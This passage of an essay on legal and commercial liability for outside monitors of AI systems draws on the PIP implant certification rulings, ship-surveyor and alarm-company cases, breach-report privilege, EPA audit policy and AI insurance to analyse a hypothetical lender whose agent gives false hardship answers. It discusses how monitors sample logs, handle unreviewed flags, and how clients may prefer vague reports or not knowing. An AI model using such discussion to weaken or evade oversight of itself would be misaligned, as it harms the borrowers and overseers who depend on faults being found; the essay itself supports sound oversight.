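In 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims over PIP breast implants from 13,456 women and rejected 6,205 others because their documents did not show that they had received the certified model (*Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*). It ordered the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, to pay each successful claimant €3,000 (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021). In 2023 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance but cancelled the compensation order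 (*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843*). It did so because the appeal court had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, which was before the fraud began and more than three years before the auditors should have noticed it. The case went to the appeal court in Lyon.

The commercial court in Toulon made the latest award on 29 January 2026. It ordered final compensation of €6,000 to €47,000 each for 371 women, most of them British, EFE reported. Earlier orders had provided only advances. The women's lawyer expects more decisions over the next two years. By then, more than 15 years will have passed since inspectors found the gel.

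Courts have also protected certifiers. A surveyor first asked for permanent repairs to a ship, then allowed it to sail with temporary ones. The ship sank, and the cargo's owners sued the surveyor's organisation. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the organisation owed them no duty of care, partly because shipping law already divided such losses between shipowners and cargo owners. The French case involved bodily injury and a certification system meant to protect patients, which may explain much of the difference.

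### What carries over to AI, and what no court has decided

The rule from the Abacus case should carry over more easily than other parts of these cases, because it comes from general contract law and has little to do with alarms. A New York court could reasonably apply it to a monitor that confirmed the hardship fault and said nothing for weeks.

The Court of Appeals let the skyscraper's owner sue Holmes for negligence as well as breach of contract, because a fire alarm company's work affects the public interest. It did not allow a negligence claim over the burglar alarms. An AI monitor at a lender seems closer to a burglar alarm company, since the losses are financial. A monitor at a hospital is closer to a fire alarm company, so its contract might matter less and patients might have a better chance of suing it.

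The monitor also has an equivalent duty to follow up warning signs. If the lender's log feed suddenly falls from 600 hardship conversations a day to 100 while the number of borrowers stays the same, the monitor could still read its 30 conversations. But a careful monitor would ask about the missing 500, which are rather like the missing gel purchases.

No court seems to have ruled on the liability of an outside monitor of an AI system. One open question is whether a monitor knows about a fault that its classifier has flagged but nobody has reviewed. If a false answer is one of hundreds of unread flags that day, a borrower might argue that the monitor had found the fault, and the monitor would reply that most flags are false alarms. The Appellate Division's ruling on the ignored burglary signals favours the monitor a little, but the monitor is harder to excuse if its classifier flags the same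 false statement every day for a month.

Courts have also not decided how to split a loss between client, monitor and model supplier. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) proposes dividing liability between developers and deployers according to where the harm originates, but a monitor is neither. The EU's new product liability rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but they compensate injury, damaged property and lost data, not unexpected interest.

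### When it is cheaper not to know

A written finding helps borrowers prove that the lender knew about the fault. In some legal systems, that proof can lead to punitive damages, and it makes regulators less forgiving. A client may therefore prefer not to learn about faults in its system.

Suppose the lender pays $40 per affected borrower for a fault it did not know about and $120 for one it knew about. Without a monitor, the fault runs for 90 days before complaints reveal it, which costs the lender 9,000 × $40 = $360,000. With a monitor, the lender pays $12,000 for the three days before the finding, then $12,000 for each day it fails to act, plus the annual fee. If there is one such fault a year, the monitor saves the lender money when

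$12,000 + $12,000 × days to act + $240,000 < $360,000

which means acting in under nine days. A lender that acts within a day saves $96,000. One that takes two weeks pays $60,000 more than if it had never hired a monitor.

If a finding did not raise what the lender pays per borrower, the monitor would be worth hiring if the lender acted within 27 days instead of nine. If the lender bore the full $200 that each borrower loses, with or without a finding, the monitor would be worth hiring even if the lender took 74 days to act. The extra liability after a finding mostly discourages clients that expect to be slow from hiring a monitor, and their customers need one more than most.

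Such a client might also keep the monitor but ask it to report by phone, or to write that "some responses may benefit from review". This is a poor strategy because the logs still exist and a borrower's lawyer can question the person who made the call. Courts can also hold a company responsible for what it should have known, as they did with TÜV Rheinland. The monitor faces a greater risk, because a report too vague to act on may look like no report at all. It should insist on including the rate, the examples and the date.

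### Privilege, safe harbours and compulsory monitoring

Some clients try to keep findings confidential by having a law firm hire the monitor, so that its reports count as preparation for a lawsuit. This often fails. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to give a security firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing the bank. A law firm had directed the work, but the judges thought Capital One would have ordered a similar report anyway. Target had more success after its breach because it ran a separate investigation for its lawyers. Daily monitoring of an AI agent is ordinary business, so the lender's claim to confidentiality would be weak. Privilege also protects only documents and communications, not the facts they describe, and the false answers would remain in the logs.

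Privilege also gets in the way of repairs. The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and two colleagues interviewed more than sixty people involved in responding to data breaches and found that lawyers often told investigators not to make recommendations and limited who at the client could see the conclusions. The owner of the lender's agent needs the finding on the day the monitor writes it. The lender could ask its lawyers for a separate, confidential opinion on its legal position without changing the finding or restricting who sees it.

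A safe harbour legally protects a company that meets defined conditions. If having a monitor is enough to qualify, companies will buy the cheapest one. The protection should depend on repairing faults, as the presumption in Ohio's bill does. California's new law gives an audit no fixed effect in court.

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has had a policy under which a company that finds a violation through its own audit can avoid the punitive part of a fine if it reports the violation within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60. The company still has to give up any significant profit from the violation, and repeat offenders do not qualify. For the lender, 60 days would mean 6,000 more false answers, so a similar policy for AI should require the company to restrict the system within a day or two. The environmental policy also does not protect a company from lawsuits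 by people it has harmed, which seems right, because borrowers should not lose their compensation when a lender reports a fault to a regulator quickly.

If monitoring is compulsory, a client can no longer choose not to look for faults, but it can still choose a lenient monitor unless someone else makes the choice. Compulsory monitoring also suits large systems better than small ones. Suppose a lender a tenth of the size has 60 hardship conversations a day, of which ten contain false answers. Over 90 days its borrowers lose $180,000, less than the monitor's annual fee. The fee would not fall by nine-tenths, because the monitor would still have to read about 30 conversations a day to be equally sure of catching the fault. A law could make monitoring compulsory above a set number of people affected, and combine this with protection from fines for companies that restrict the system and repair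 the fault on time.

### Insurance

Insurers have long made cover depend on customers having safeguards and keeping them in repair. American property policies often exclude fire damage if the customer knew that a sprinkler or alarm was out of order and did not tell the insurer. Similar terms for AI could require the lender to keep a monitor running and to restrict the agent within a day of a serious finding. This would give the lender a financial reason to act that it otherwise lacks. But a condition that is too strict leaves borrowers worse off, because a lender that misses a deadline loses its cover and may be unable to pay them.

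Companies certified under AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, can seek insurance against their agents' failures. The standard covers security, safety, reliability, data protection, accountability and effects on society. A certified company must have written plans for responding to harmful or invented answers. An independent auditor checks its controls, and at least every three months testers try to make its agent fail.

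An insurer that pays for failures has a better reason to demand honest tests than a certifier that only collects fees. But it still wants to sell policies, and it cares only about the losses it covers. Between quarterly tests, the lender's agent could give about 9,000 false answers, so someone still needs to read a certified agent's conversations.

Ordinary insurance policies may not cover the agent. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the hardship claims would probably fall under professional liability insurance. For that type of insurance, W. R. Berkley has drafted an "absolute" exclusion for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

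Such an exclusion could leave the lender to bear the loss itself if it has also signed a clause like Diebold's, because it would have promised to look only to its insurer, which would have no duty to pay. The lender should check its policy before it signs the monitor's contract and at each renewal. It should also read the monitor's policy. A monitor's entire business concerns AI, so a broad exclusion might leave it uninsured, and a small company without insurance is unlikely to be able to pay the $720,000 it promised.

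A finding can also affect the customer's insurance cover. Professional liability policies usually cover claims made during the policy year and exclude problems the customer knew about before the policy began. Suppose the finding arrives on 5 March, the lender's policy renews on 1 April, and borrowers sue in June. The old policy has ended, and the insurer can refuse to pay under the new one because the lender already knew about the problem. Many policies still cover later lawsuits if the customer reports the likely claim before the policy year ends. The lender should therefore send a copy of every serious finding to the person who buys its insurance.
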